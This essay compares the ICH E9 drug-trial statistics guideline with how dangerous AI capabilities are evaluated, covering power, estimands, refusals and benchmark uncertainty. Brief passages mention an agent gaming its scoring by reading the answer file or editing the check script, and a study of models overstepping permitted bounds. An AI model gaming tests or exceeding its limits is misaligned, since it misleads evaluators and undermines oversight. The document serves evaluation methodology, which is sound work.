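# Statistical Standards of Evidence: ICH E9 for Drug Trials and the Evaluation of Dangerous AI Capabilities

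## What ICH E9 does and what AI capability evaluations are used for

ICH E9, *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*, is an international guideline on the statistics of drug trials. Regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on its text in February 1998. It covers a trial from planning to final report, including which question to ask, which outcome to measure, how many patients to enrol, how to keep chance and bias from distorting the result, and what to disclose afterwards. Its main readers are the companies that run trials to get permission to sell a medicine (called sponsors) and the officials who decide whether to grant it.

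A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. AI developers and government institutes run these tests on new models, and developers cite the results when they explain how risky a model is.

In both drug trials and AI capability evaluations, someone, often the product's maker, collects a limited amount of noisy data, and someone must decide from those data whether the product may reach the public. Drug regulators have had agreed rules for this situation for nearly three decades, while AI evaluators have none yet, so E9 is an obvious model to try. It won't fit everywhere, because its rules are designed for trials that can enrol only a limited number of patients, who differ from one another, whereas a tester can run the same software a thousand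 times.

### ICH and the writing of E9

ICH stands for the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use, which began as a conference. A company that wanted to sell one drug in several regions had to satisfy several agencies with different technical requirements. *International Conference on Harmonisation; Draft Guideline on Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1997), a notice from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes one goal of harmonisation as finding and then reducing these differences. The notice lists six bodies behind ICH: a public authority and an industry association from each of the European Union, Japan and the United States.

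The conference became a permanent council in October 2015, after 25 years, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) page *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals*. By June 2026 it had 25 members and 43 observers, according to the Swiss regulator Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026). Experts from industry and the agencies write the technical content together, but under the reforms that the trade journal PharmTech (2015) described, regulators can adopt a guideline without industry's agreement.

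E9 dates from the earlier, smaller ICH. Lewis (1999), in *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials (ICH E9)*, gave a short insider's account of the drafting. ICH's steering committee decided in 1995 to add a statistical guideline, and twelve statisticians wrote it, four from each region, half of them from regulators and half from companies. They started from the European agencies' statistical guideline of December 1994 and also drew heavily on a Japanese text of 1992 and an American one of 1988. They chose to write down principles and leave detailed procedures to others, and they wanted people who weren't statisticians to be able to read the result. After a public consultation in 1997, the steering committee recommended the final text on 5 February 1998. Lewis said it represented a very wide consensus, perhaps one of the widest ever reached on statistical method, but did not claim that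 everyone agreed with all of it.

Each region then issued its own edition. The European one, ICH's *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), came into operation in September 1998, and the American one, FDA's *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), appeared in the same month. (In 2019 ICH added an addendum on estimands, which are precise statements of the quantity a study is meant to estimate.)

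E9 is not legally binding. According to a notice on the first page of the American edition, it binds neither FDA nor the public, and a sponsor may take another approach that satisfies the statutes and regulations. The word "should" appears throughout the text, and FDA explained in a later guidance that in its documents the word means recommended, not required. Still, ICH expects its regulatory members to implement the guidelines they adopt, and FDA can reject a sponsor's application, so ignoring E9 could hurt the sponsor's chances of approval.

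### The basic ideas in one small trial

Suppose a company is testing a new pill for high blood pressure. It enrols 200 patients and gives 100 the pill and 100 a placebo. After twelve weeks, it counts how many in each group have a diastolic pressure below 90 mmHg, a common cut-off mentioned in E9. That count is the trial's endpoint, the outcome used to answer its main question. The figures below are fictional.

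E9 ranks randomisation and blinding as the most important design techniques against bias, meaning anything that systematically shifts the result away from the truth. In a randomised trial, a computer assigns patients to treatments by chance. Otherwise a doctor might steer healthier patients towards the new drug, perhaps without noticing, and the groups would differ before treatment began. Random assignment tends to make the groups alike, even in respects that nobody thought to measure, and it provides a basis for the later statistical calculations because chance alone decided who got which treatment. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the staff who treat and assess them know who has the real drug, so hopes for the drug cannot influence the measurements. Enrolling more patients reduces random error but not bias, so a large biased trial just gives the wrong answer more precisely.

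The rest of the vocabulary deals with luck. The company's statistician begins with a null hypothesis, here that the pill makes no difference, and asks whether the data would be surprising if that were true. A Type I error is concluding that the pill works when it doesn't, and a Type II error is missing the effect of a pill that does work. Power is the probability of avoiding a Type II error if the pill has an effect of a given size.

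According to E9, sponsors conventionally set the Type I error rate at 5 percent or less and the Type II error rate at 10 to 20 percent, which means a power of 80 to 90 percent. E9 allows other values. It also says that a low Type II error rate is in the sponsor's interest, especially when a trial would be hard to repeat.

Say that 40 percent of patients would reach the target on placebo, and the company hopes for 60 percent on the pill. Write $p_0$ and $p_1$ for those two rates and $n$ for the number of patients in each group. A standard approximation for the power is

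$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{p_1-p_0}{\sqrt{\dfrac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\dfrac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}}-1.96\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and 1.96 is the cut-off that goes with a 5 percent Type I error in a two-sided test, one that would also notice if the pill did harm. With $n = 100$ the bracket comes to about 0.93 and the power to 82 percent, inside the conventional range. Reaching 90 percent takes 127 patients per group. With only 20 per group the power drops to about 25 percent, so three such trials out of four would miss a perfectly good drug.

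In the trial, 58 of 100 patients on the pill reach the target, compared with 41 of 100 on placebo. The difference is 17 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3 to 31 points. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in 95 percent of repetitions of the trial. This interval excludes zero, so the statistician rejects the null hypothesis. It also gives a range for the size of the effect, which the word "significant" alone does not. The data are compatible with both a 3-point gain, which would barely justify a prescription, and a 31-point gain, which would be a major benefit. Under E9, estimates of an effect should come with confidence intervals whenever possible, and in a confirmatory trial the size of the effect matters as much as the test.

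Suppose instead that the company had tested 20 patients per group and found 11 successes against 9. The difference is 10 points, and the interval runs from roughly −21 to +41. The result isn't significant, but it doesn't show that the pill does nothing, because the interval includes the 20-point gain the company was hoping for. The trial was too small to tell. Similarly, when a trial compares a new drug with an established one, E9 calls it inappropriate to conclude that the two are equivalent because a test found no significant difference. To show equivalence, a sponsor must name in advance the largest difference that is still clinically acceptable, and the whole interval must fall within that margin. The difference between failing to find an effect and showing that there is none matters a great deal for AI, where evaluators often want to report that a model *cannot* do something.

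The remaining distinction, between confirmatory and exploratory trials, concerns when the hypothesis was chosen. If the pill shows no overall effect but an analyst goes through the subgroups and finds that women over sixty did rather well, the effect may be real. But anyone who looks at twenty subgroups of a useless pill should expect about one of them to pass a 5 percent test. E9 defines a confirmatory trial as an adequately controlled trial that tests hypotheses stated in advance. In an exploratory trial, the choice of hypothesis may depend on the data. Such a trial can add to the evidence that a drug works, but it cannot be the formal proof. One trial may contain both kinds of analysis if the protocol (the plan written before the trial begins) makes clear which is which.

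### Strict about benefit, looser about harm

The rules in the example concern efficacy, or whether a drug does any good. Dangerous-capability evaluations are about harm, which E9 covers in section 6 with a considerably softer standard. The efficacy rules are therefore the wrong comparison for these evaluations, although there is some truth to the claim that drug regulators insist on hard statistics and AI companies get by without them.

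According to ICH E9, sponsors can anticipate some side effects of a drug and watch for them, but the range of possible side effects is very large and unforeseen ones are always possible. Early trials reveal only blatant toxicity, and even later, larger trials generally lack the power to detect new adverse effects. Conclusive safety information from confirmatory trials is therefore "the exception rather than the rule". For most trials, ICH E9 recommends describing the safety data and adding confidence intervals where they help. Significance tests have a more limited role, often to flag which of many laboratory measurements deserve a second look.

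In the blood-pressure trial, for example, suppose that two patients on the pill and one on placebo suffer liver injury. The difference would not be statistically significant on any test, which sounds reassuring. But the 95 percent confidence interval from the same data runs from about 4 fewer injuries per hundred patients on the pill to about 6 more, and 6 more would end the drug's development. ICH E9 prefers confidence intervals in safety work because they show the considerable imprecision that comes with rare events.

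ICH E9 also reverses the usual priority between the two types of error when it covers safety. Efficacy trials limit Type I error most tightly, because the main fear is that a useless drug will reach the market. If a sponsor tests for dozens of side effects, some adjustment for the number of tests is appropriate, but according to section 6 the Type II error is usually the greater concern, because it means missing a real harm rather than wrongly suspecting a harmless drug.

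What E9 offers in place of conclusive tests is breadth. Sponsors should report all adverse events, whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused them, and should pool the safety data from all human exposure to the drug, because the larger sample gives the best chance of catching rare effects. (The pooled data have a weakness of their own: for much of them there is no comparison group, so it is hard to know how many of the events would have happened anyway.)

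So an AI developer who publishes test scores with a sober description and no formal hypothesis test is not obviously doing worse than a drug company does with most of its safety data. But section 6 of E9 also calls for confirmatory evidence, similar to that for an efficacy claim, when a sponsor makes a specific safety claim, for instance that its drug is safer than a competitor's or just as safe. By the same logic, a developer can describe what happened when experts questioned a model without this stronger kind of evidence, but needs it to claim that the model gives no meaningful help to someone building a weapon.

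The justification for ICH E9's leniency on side effects is also weaker for AI evaluations. Drug sponsors could not be expected to state hypotheses about side effects that nobody had foreseen, but AI evaluators usually know which capability they are looking for before they start. Often a developer has already published a capability threshold, the level of ability at which extra safeguards or restrictions apply. Evaluators can therefore fix the hypothesis in advance for capabilities they already plan to test, although open-ended probing will always be useful because models can surprise their testers.

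Which mistake counts as a Type I error depends on the test's starting assumption. A safety comparison normally starts by assuming no extra harm, so missing a danger is a Type II error. An evaluator who wants to show that a model is below a threshold does better to assume that the capability is present and test whether the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. In this rule-out test, missing a danger is a Type I error. E9's trials that test whether a new drug is no worse than an old one work the same way.

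| Kind of test | Starting assumption | Type I error | Type II error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy trial | The drug has no effect | A useless drug passes | A working drug fails |
| Usual comparison of side effects | The drug adds no harm | A harmless drug comes under suspicion | A real harm goes unnoticed |
| Rule-out test of an AI capability | The capability is at or above the threshold | False clearance: a dangerous model passes | False alarm: a model below the threshold does not pass |

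### What AI evaluators run, and what depends on it

The easiest dangerous-capability evaluation to run is a fixed list of questions, usually called a benchmark. The tester puts the questions to the model, for example about why a laboratory procedure failed, and scores the answers against a key, with human graders or with another model. Small changes in format can matter. When OpenAI tested its o3 model in 2025, it converted ProtocolQA, a published multiple-choice benchmark on laboratory protocols, to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. A benchmark is quick to repeat on every new model, but it measures what the model can answer, which is only indirect evidence of what a person could do with it.

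Agent tasks are closer to real actions than benchmark questions are. The tester gives the model tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and a goal that takes many steps, for example finding a flaw in a practice server and using it to retrieve a hidden file. The model works alone and either succeeds or fails, so the natural measure is the share of attempts that succeed. Each attempt costs more to run than a benchmark question, and testers usually run fewer of them.

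Studies with human participants look most like drug trials. Researchers randomise people to work with or without access to an AI system and compare how well the two groups do. The difference is the uplift, or what the AI system adds to people's other resources. Anthropic's 2025 report on the Claude 4 models described a controlled trial of this kind, which measured how much AI assistance helped with acquiring and planning a biological weapon. Evaluators also use red-teaming, in which experts probe a model freely for weaknesses. This is exploratory work in E9's terms.

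Developers' own teams do much of this testing, and outside evaluators and government AI safety or security institutes do the rest. The developers and several of the institutes publish results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) notes that the people who run and review the tests often work under intense time pressure, because model reports follow commercial release schedules. It says the results feed into the companies' own frontier safety policies, voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Some of the decisions are hard to reverse, because a developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them for anyone to download.

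A drug company runs its own trials, but an agency decides whether to approve the drug. Sponsors had reason to follow E9, even though it is not binding, because the agency could refuse their applications. Under a voluntary safety policy, an AI developer typically chooses the tests, runs many of them, interprets the scores and decides whether to release the model, and there need not be anyone else with the power to refuse.

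Such an authority would also have no text to cite yet. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) found no widely used standard for documenting dangerous-capability evaluations, and noted that many model reports omit how the developers ran the tests, what the results were, or how the results affected the judgement of risk. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) described AI evaluation as a field with "virtually no established standards of best practice". Organisations even use the word "uplift" differently. The research organisation RAND has used it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI institute for the help that a bad actor might get with a harmful task, and OpenAI for the improvement of one model over an earlier one.

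As remedies, the 2025 paper proposes a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, and the 2026 paper proposes 33 guidelines for randomised trials. AI evaluation is still at an earlier stage than drug statistics had reached in 1995. ICH's twelve statisticians had to reconcile three official texts that companies and agencies already knew, whereas AI evaluators are still proposing first versions. Meanwhile, a government that wants to combine findings from several studies has to cope with different definitions, outcome measures and methods of analysis.

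## Stating exactly what is being estimated

In the previous section's fictional blood-pressure trial, every patient took the assigned treatment for all twelve weeks. In real trials, some patients stop because of side effects, and others add a second drug because their pressure is still too high. If a patient on placebo adds a second drug in week six and reaches the target in week twelve, should that count as a success for placebo? AI evaluators face the same kind of question when a model refuses a task or runs out of budget halfway through.

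### Why ICH amended E9

The 1998 text of E9 recommended the intention-to-treat principle, under which the sponsor follows every patient to the end of the trial and compares the groups as randomly assigned, whatever treatment the patients went on to take. Many sponsors used the phrase without following the principle. *Treatment switching in evidence synthesis in oncology*, a review of how researchers pool the results of cancer trials, describes analyses labeled intention-to-treat that stopped following patients after an event such as a switch of treatment. Those analyses estimated the effect the drug would have if nobody switched, which a reader could easily miss.

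Training slides from ICH (2021) describe a diabetes trial that the sponsor and FDA analysed differently. The endpoint was the change over 24 weeks in HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, and some patients needed extra "rescue" medication. The sponsor discarded every reading after the start of rescue medication and carried the last earlier reading forward. FDA's reviewer used the later readings too. The analyses differed because they estimated different effects, not because either side made an arithmetical mistake. The sponsor was estimating, roughly, what the drug does when no rescue medication is available, while FDA was estimating what happens when doctors prescribe the drug and add rescue medication as needed. The sponsor had never stated which effect it wanted to estimate, so its main analysis did not estimate the one FDA cared about.

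The slides also describe a trial of medicines to maintain weight and strength in people dying of cancer. The analysts treated deaths as missing data and filled in week-12 measurements for patients who had already died.

ICH's remedy was its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), or E9(R1), which FDA issued as *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). Under E9(R1), a sponsor first writes down the estimand, the quantity it wants to know. It then chooses an estimator, the method of calculation, which produces an estimate, the number in the report.

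To specify an estimand, the sponsor states the treatment and what it is up against, the population of patients, the variable (the endpoint), and a population-level summary such as the difference between two proportions. It must also say how it will deal with intercurrent events. These are events after treatment begins that, in ICH's words, "affect either the interpretation or the existence of the measurements". Stopping the drug, adding another one and dying are the usual examples. (ICH's slides count the handling of these events as a fifth attribute. *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026) counts four attributes and argues that the addendum never intended a fifth. Nothing practical hangs on it, since the sponsor has to state the handling either way.)

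Intercurrent events differ from missing data. A patient who stops taking the pill but still comes to the clinic has had an intercurrent event, and the clinic can still measure her blood pressure. If a patient moves abroad and never returns, her later readings are missing. Before the trial starts, the sponsor has to decide what a reading taken after a patient stops the pill means, whereas missing readings are a problem for the analysis.

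### Five strategies and three answers

The FDA lists five strategies for intercurrent events. We can compare them by supposing that some patients in the blood-pressure trial add a second drug. Of the 100 patients on the pill, 12 add one, and 8 of those 12 reach the target. Of the 100 on placebo, 30 add one, and 18 of those 30 reach the target. The totals are still 58 successes on the pill and 41 on placebo.

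The *treatment policy* strategy uses the outcome whether or not the event occurred. The pill's benefit is then 58 minus 41, or 17 percentage points, which is the effect of prescribing the pill and letting doctors add whatever they normally would. The older name for this idea is the intention-to-treat principle. The strategy cannot be used when the event is death, because the outcome can't be measured afterward.

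A *composite* strategy makes the event part of the outcome. If needing a second drug counts as failure, the score is 50 against 23 and the benefit rises to 27 points. Cancer trials do this when they measure progression-free survival, where either tumour growth or death counts as failure.

A *hypothetical* strategy means estimating what would have happened without the event, here if no second drug had been available. Nobody observed that for the 42 patients who took one, so the statistician has to predict it. If they would have done as well as the other patients in their group, the rates are 57 and 33 percent and the benefit is 24 points. If none of them would have reached the target, the benefit is 27 points again. FDA accepts that it may be useful to estimate what would have happened without rescue medication, but doubts the value of estimating how patients would have done if they had kept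 taking a drug that was making them ill.

A *while on treatment* strategy uses the measurements up to the event. It suits a drug that relieves symptoms in terminally ill patients, where a doctor may want to know how comfortable they were while alive. The strategy is riskier when the event comes sooner in one group than in the other.

A *principal stratum* strategy narrows the population to patients who would respond to treatment in a certain way, such as those who would manage without a second drug whether they took the pill or the placebo. This group differs from the 88 and 70 patients who did manage without one, because some of the 88 would have needed a second drug on placebo. Each patient got only one treatment, so nobody can tell which patients those are. Vaccine researchers face the same problem when they ask whether a vaccine makes infections milder among people who would catch the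 disease despite vaccination.

So the same 200 patients support an effect of 17, 24 or 27 points.

### The dispute over randomisation

After ICH named five strategies, sponsors began to use all of them, and some statisticians think this did damage. In *A Perspective on the Appropriate Implementation of ICH E9(R1) Addendum Strategies*, Fleming, Carroll and colleagues (2025) object to basing a trial's main analysis on the while-on-treatment, hypothetical or principal stratum strategies. They argue that discarding data because of something that happened after randomisation can undo the balance that randomisation created. Three of the seven authors work at FDA.

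Their example has a population that is three-quarters vigorous and one-quarter frail, and a drug whose only effect is to harm the frail, who quickly stop taking it. To use invented rates, suppose 80 percent of vigorous and 40 percent of frail patients do well without the drug, and the drug lowers the second figure to 20 percent. Then 70 percent of the control group do well, compared with 65 percent of everyone assigned to the drug. But the patients still taking the drug are all vigorous, and 80 percent of them do well. Comparing only those patients with the control group would show a 10-point benefit from a drug that actually lowers the success rate by 5 points.

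Real patients who stop treatment are often doing badly too. In EXSCEL, a trial of the diabetes drug exenatide, patients who stopped their assigned treatment had roughly five to ten times the rate of major cardiovascular events in the next 30 days as those who stayed on it. Fleming and colleagues therefore want the treatment policy strategy as the default, with a composite strategy for events such as death. They allow exceptions for events clearly unrelated to the treatment, such as the war in Ukraine, which could justify ending follow-up at a trial's Ukrainian sites in February 2022.

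Keene, Wright and Fletcher (2025), in *Commentary on Fleming et al*, defend the other strategies. Two of the three work for drug companies and the third consults for the industry. They point out that treatment policy measures the effect of being *assigned* a drug, so if a patient gives up on a useless drug and recovers on a good one, the useless drug gets the credit. Treatment policy also needs strong assumptions when patients can't be followed after they stop the drug, since somebody must guess which other drugs they took and how well those worked. They say that simply counting the patients who stopped in each group would reveal the problem with the frail patients. They cite Drury, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference*, to support the point that every strategy can define a proper causal effect. Morris, Ocampo and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal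 Perspective on "Appropriate Implementation of ICH E9(R1) Addendum Strategies"*, also disagree with Fleming's group and propose judging a strategy by its "tangibility", or practical usefulness.

Keene and colleagues seem right that no single strategy answers every worthwhile question. But defining a causal effect is easier than estimating one, and on estimation Fleming and colleagues have the stronger argument, because an estimate of a hypothetical effect is only as reliable as the guess about unobserved outcomes behind it.

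AI evaluators can sometimes measure the hypothetical outcome, because a developer can often rerun a task on a version of the model that doesn't refuse. A drug company has no way to rerun a patient's last six months without the side effects.

### An estimand for a dangerous capability

*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) reviews how researchers measure the benefit of giving AI agents extra tools and skills, and applies the attributes of E9(R1) to these agents. The same attributes work for a dangerous capability. The table compares the blood-pressure trial with a hypothetical test of whether an agent can break into computers.

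| Attribute | Blood-pressure trial | Hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment, or system | The pill against placebo, with a second drug allowed | One fixed version of the model, with a command line, a set token budget per attempt and refusal safeguards off |
| Population | Adults with high blood pressure | Servers with flaws like those in the test's 50 practice servers |
| Variable | Diastolic pressure below 90 mmHg at week twelve | The agent retrieves the hidden file by exploiting the flaw, within budget |
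| Summary | Difference between two proportions | Share of servers on which at least one of ten attempts succeeds |
| Other intercurrent events | Second drug: use the reading anyway | Server crash: rerun the attempt |

The first row needs the most detail. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) stresses that an agent's score belongs to a whole configuration: the model, the software around it (the scaffold), the tools, the prompts, the stopping rule and the budget. Changing any one of these can change the result. Zhang cites a study of web-browsing agents by Hajimiri and colleagues, in which the gains from an add-on could vanish once the plain agent was allowed more steps at a comparable budget. A report that a model "scored 12 percent" is therefore incomplete without the budget, as a drug trial report would be without the dose.

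Whether safeguards are on or off also belongs in this row, because it determines whose behaviour the result describes. Testing with safeguards on estimates what an ordinary user could get from the product, while testing with them off comes closer to estimating what someone could do after stealing the weights or getting round the refusals. Either is reasonable to estimate, but a developer who measures the first and reports it as the second makes the same mistake as the diabetes sponsor.

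The population can be tasks, as in the table, or people. The answer to "Does the model help someone make a pathogen?" differs between biology undergraduates and working virologists, so an uplift study has to specify which group it covers.

The choice of summary looks like a technicality, but it can change the answer completely. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

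$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 4 percent, the chance of at least one success is 34 percent in ten attempts and 98 percent in a hundred. This calculation can fail when the 4 percent is an average over many tasks. An agent that always breaks into the same 2 of the 50 servers and never into the other 48 also succeeds in 4 percent of attempts, but with ten attempts per server it still breaks into only 4 percent of them. An evaluator who wants the chance of at least one success therefore has to record results for each task.

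Which summary is right depends on how much time the attacker loses when an attempt fails. A hacker who can see at once that an attack failed will try again, so the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is the better description. Someone following a laboratory protocol may learn only after weeks of work that step three was wrong, so the single-attempt success rate is more accurate for them.

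### Events that spoil an attempt

Evaluators handle refusals in opposite ways. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of agents on biosecurity tasks, leaves refused runs out of its pass rate and reports refusals separately. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, counts refused runs of the hacking benchmark Cybench as failures. The two kinds of score therefore measure different quantities. *EgoIntent* (2026), a benchmark for understanding video, uses one rule for its overall score and another for its controlled experiments, and warns that the two "address different estimands".

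Some tool failures have nothing to do with the model. A power cut in the tester's data centre is an outside event, like the war in Ukraine, and rerunning the attempt does no harm. Other failures depend on the model. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026), which studied how agents react when their tools return broken data, excluded 84 of 480 runs for technical errors. Llama models tended to retry endlessly when they met an error code they didn't recognise, while the GPT models had no exclusions. The paper had a different purpose and argues that its comparison of the valid runs still holds. In a capability test, though, an endless loop is a failure, and dropping those runs would make the models that loop look more capable than they are.

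Runs that exhaust their budget raise a similar problem. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) reports on models that overstep their permitted bounds. The researchers excluded 25 runs in which the model GLM-5.3 used up its limit of 12 calls, but counted six unfinished runs by other models, because they had fixed the two rules at different times. The three main comparisons held when they recounted, but restoring the 25 runs changed two of the GLM-5.3 results from an increase to no clear change. For a capability test, the simplest fix is to include the budget in the definition of the variable ("retrieves the file within two million tokens"), so that running out counts as a failure. The claim then doesn't extend to larger budgets.

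A test item is contaminated if the model saw its answer in training. A model that remembers the answer scores better than it would on a fresh task of the same kind. Evaluators have to plan for contamination as they do for intercurrent events, although it isn't strictly one because it happens before the test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tries to prevent contamination by withholding the test data from developers in an evaluation programme it announced in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

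An agent might also game the scoring by finding the answer file on the test machine or editing the script that checks its work. The scorer then records a success although the agent never exploited the server's flaw. Relabelling the run as a failure is not quite right either, since the agent may never have tried to exploit the flaw. It is better to close the loophole and run the attempt again.

A provider may update a model in the middle of a study, as if a drug manufacturer had changed the pill during a trial. Results from before and after the update belong to different systems, so the evaluator should either fix the version in advance or analyse the two periods separately.

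### The arithmetic of refusals

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 200 different tasks, with one attempt at each. The model refuses 120 and succeeds at 8 of the other 80. The success rate is 4 percent (8 out of 200) if refusals count as failures and 10 percent (8 out of 80) if they are excluded.

The 4 percent is a sound estimate of how often this system, with its refusals in place, completes such a task when someone asks once. The 10 percent describes only the tasks that the model chose to answer. Neither is the rate that the model would reach if it never refused. Call the unknown success rate on the 120 refused tasks $q$. The rate without refusals is then

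$$\frac{8+120q}{200}=0.04+0.6q$$

This equals 10 percent only if $q$ is also 10 percent, which would mean the refused tasks resemble the answered ones. The rate is 4 percent if the model could do none of the refused tasks and 64 percent if it could do all of them. The usual 95 percent confidence interval around 8 successes in 80 runs from about 5 to 19 percent and does not include this uncertainty. More attempts would narrow that interval, but the range from 4 to 64 percent would stay as wide as long as the model kept refusing 60 percent of the time.

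*DISCERN* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks, gives some evidence on whether refused tasks resemble answered ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused part of the benchmark, and the researchers used the scores of eight other models to judge how hard each task was. Refused tasks were slightly harder on average (0.31 against 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers note that this doesn't show that refusals are random, and the details suggest that they aren't. Of 32 families of tasks, Claude refused 12 entirely and 16 never. It refused all ten tasks in one fairly easy group about proteins but answered all four in a much harder group about genetics. Refusals seem to have depended more on subject matter than on difficulty, and subject matter is the main concern in a dangerous-capability test.

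The same mistake can arise with other events within a run. Zhang cites work by Cho and Park on agents that can look up stored skills. On the tasks where the agents looked up a skill, they did better when the researchers reran those tasks with the skills disabled. But the agents had originally done better on those tasks than on the ones where they didn't look up a skill, so comparing the two sets of tasks would make the skills seem helpful.

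The best course is to measure $q$ by running the 120 tasks on a version of the model with its refusals removed, as long as the removal hasn't damaged the model's abilities. An evaluator who can't do this can at least report the whole range. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of models as graders, reports worst-case bounds after one model declined a quarter of a set of items that another answered in full. E9(R1) suggests a tipping-point analysis to find how wrong an assumption must be before the conclusion changes. If the threshold in this example were 20 percent, $q$ would have to reach about 27 percent for the result to cross it. An expert could look at the refused tasks and judge whether a $q$ that high is believable.

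A developer has an obvious reason to prefer the 4 percent, because in a rule-out test every refusal counted as a failure moves the model closer to clearance. In an efficacy trial, counting drop-outs as failures generally has the opposite effect and makes the test stricter for the new drug. FDA has a similar worry about trials meant to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one. If patients in both groups stop their drug or take the same rescue medication, the groups' results become more alike, and a treatment policy analysis may find the drugs equally good for that reason rather than because they work equally well. A capability claim that counts refusals as failures has the same weakness, and it could stop holding once someone finds a prompt that gets past the refusals.

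### A fixed benchmark or the tasks it stands for

The population attribute is also ambiguous. NIST's February 2026 report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), separates two quantities that evaluators usually run together. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark. Generalised accuracy is performance on all the potential questions similar to them. The same number may be the best estimate of both, but it is a more uncertain estimate of generalised accuracy, because a different draw of questions would have given a different score.

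A little algebra shows how much more. Take $n$ questions with $m$ attempts at each, and let $p_i$ be the model's chance of success on question $i$. Write $W$ for the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, which measures how inconsistent the model is on a given question, and $B$ for the variance of $p_i$ from one question to the next. The variance of the average score is

$$\frac{W}{nm}\ \text{ for benchmark accuracy,}\qquad \frac{B}{n}+\frac{W}{nm}\ \text{ for generalised accuracy.}$$

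Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the model has a 90 percent chance of answering half of them correctly and a 10 percent chance on the rest. With ten attempts at each question, the 95 percent margin of error is about 2 points for benchmark accuracy and 8 for generalised accuracy. With a thousand attempts at each, the margin for benchmark accuracy falls to 0.2 points, but the margin for generalised accuracy hardly changes because only adding new questions reduces $B/n$. Rerunning the software is cheap, but it adds much less precision than it seems to when the claim is about more than the test's own questions.

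Evaluators often compute the standard error as the standard deviation of the question scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, explains that this formula gives valid intervals for generalised accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. It also notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

Keller and colleagues recommend another method, the generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), which is common in other fields and rare in AI evaluation. A simple version gives each AI model $j$ an ability $\theta_j$ and each question $i$ a difficulty $b_i$, and sets

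$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\theta_j-b_i,\qquad b_i\sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success. The statistician estimates the abilities and the spread of difficulty $\sigma^2$ from the data, then averages a model's chance of success over the whole bell curve of difficulties, including questions nobody has written. This average is the model's generalised accuracy. The extra precision comes from assuming that difficulties follow a bell curve.

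NIST tried this on 22 leading language models and three general benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, the GLMM gave about the same estimates of generalised accuracy as simpler methods, with narrower intervals. It also showed that chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were poor predictors of which questions were hard for the models.

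The method can also show whether an evaluator should add questions or repeat attempts at the existing ones. A group of models averaged about 83 percent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading small tables and spotting logical fallacies. On the table task, the models tended to give consistent results for each question but varied more between questions, so an evaluator who wanted a more precise estimate would do best to write more questions. They were less consistent on each question in the fallacy task, where extra attempts would help more.

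None of these benchmarks tests a dangerous capability, and two difficulties would arise if one did. First, the models that evaluators most want to clear are those that never succeed, and when a model has no successes, the basic fitting method pushes its estimated ability towards minus infinity. Second, generalised accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark, so for a virology quiz it covers only more quiz questions about virology. No statistical model can turn that into a claim about what somebody could do in a laboratory, so an evaluator who wants to make such a claim needs different tasks.

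## Fixing the endpoint, threshold and analysis before testing

The 200 patients in the fictional blood-pressure trial supported a benefit of 17, 24 or 27 percentage points, depending on how the analysis handled people who added a second drug. Each figure is a valid answer to a different question. But a sponsor who calculates all three before choosing the question will be tempted to choose the one that gives 27. E9 addresses this by requiring the sponsor to make its choices before anyone can see which would give the most favorable result.

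### The order of events in a drug trial

The sponsor first chooses a primary variable, E9's term for the endpoint. According to FDA's edition, "There should generally be only one primary variable", and it should give the most relevant and convincing evidence about the trial's main objective. A sponsor that measured blood pressure, headaches, sleep and mood, and led its report with whichever improved, would give a useless pill four chances to appear effective. If the four outcomes were independent and each test had a 5 percent Type I error rate, the pill would pass at least one test about 19 percent of the time.

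Naming the outcome doesn't settle much until the sponsor also defines it exactly. E9's example is death, which sounds as definite as an outcome can be. Yet a statistician could compare the proportions of patients alive after one year, or compare how long patients survived over the whole period, and the two comparisons can disagree. Blood pressure leaves even more room. If the sponsor wants a cut-off such as 90 mmHg, the protocol has to state it, because someone who has seen the readings could find a cut-off that flatters the drug. (Cut-offs also have a price. A reading of 89 and a reading of 70 count as the same success, so the trial loses power and needs more patients.)

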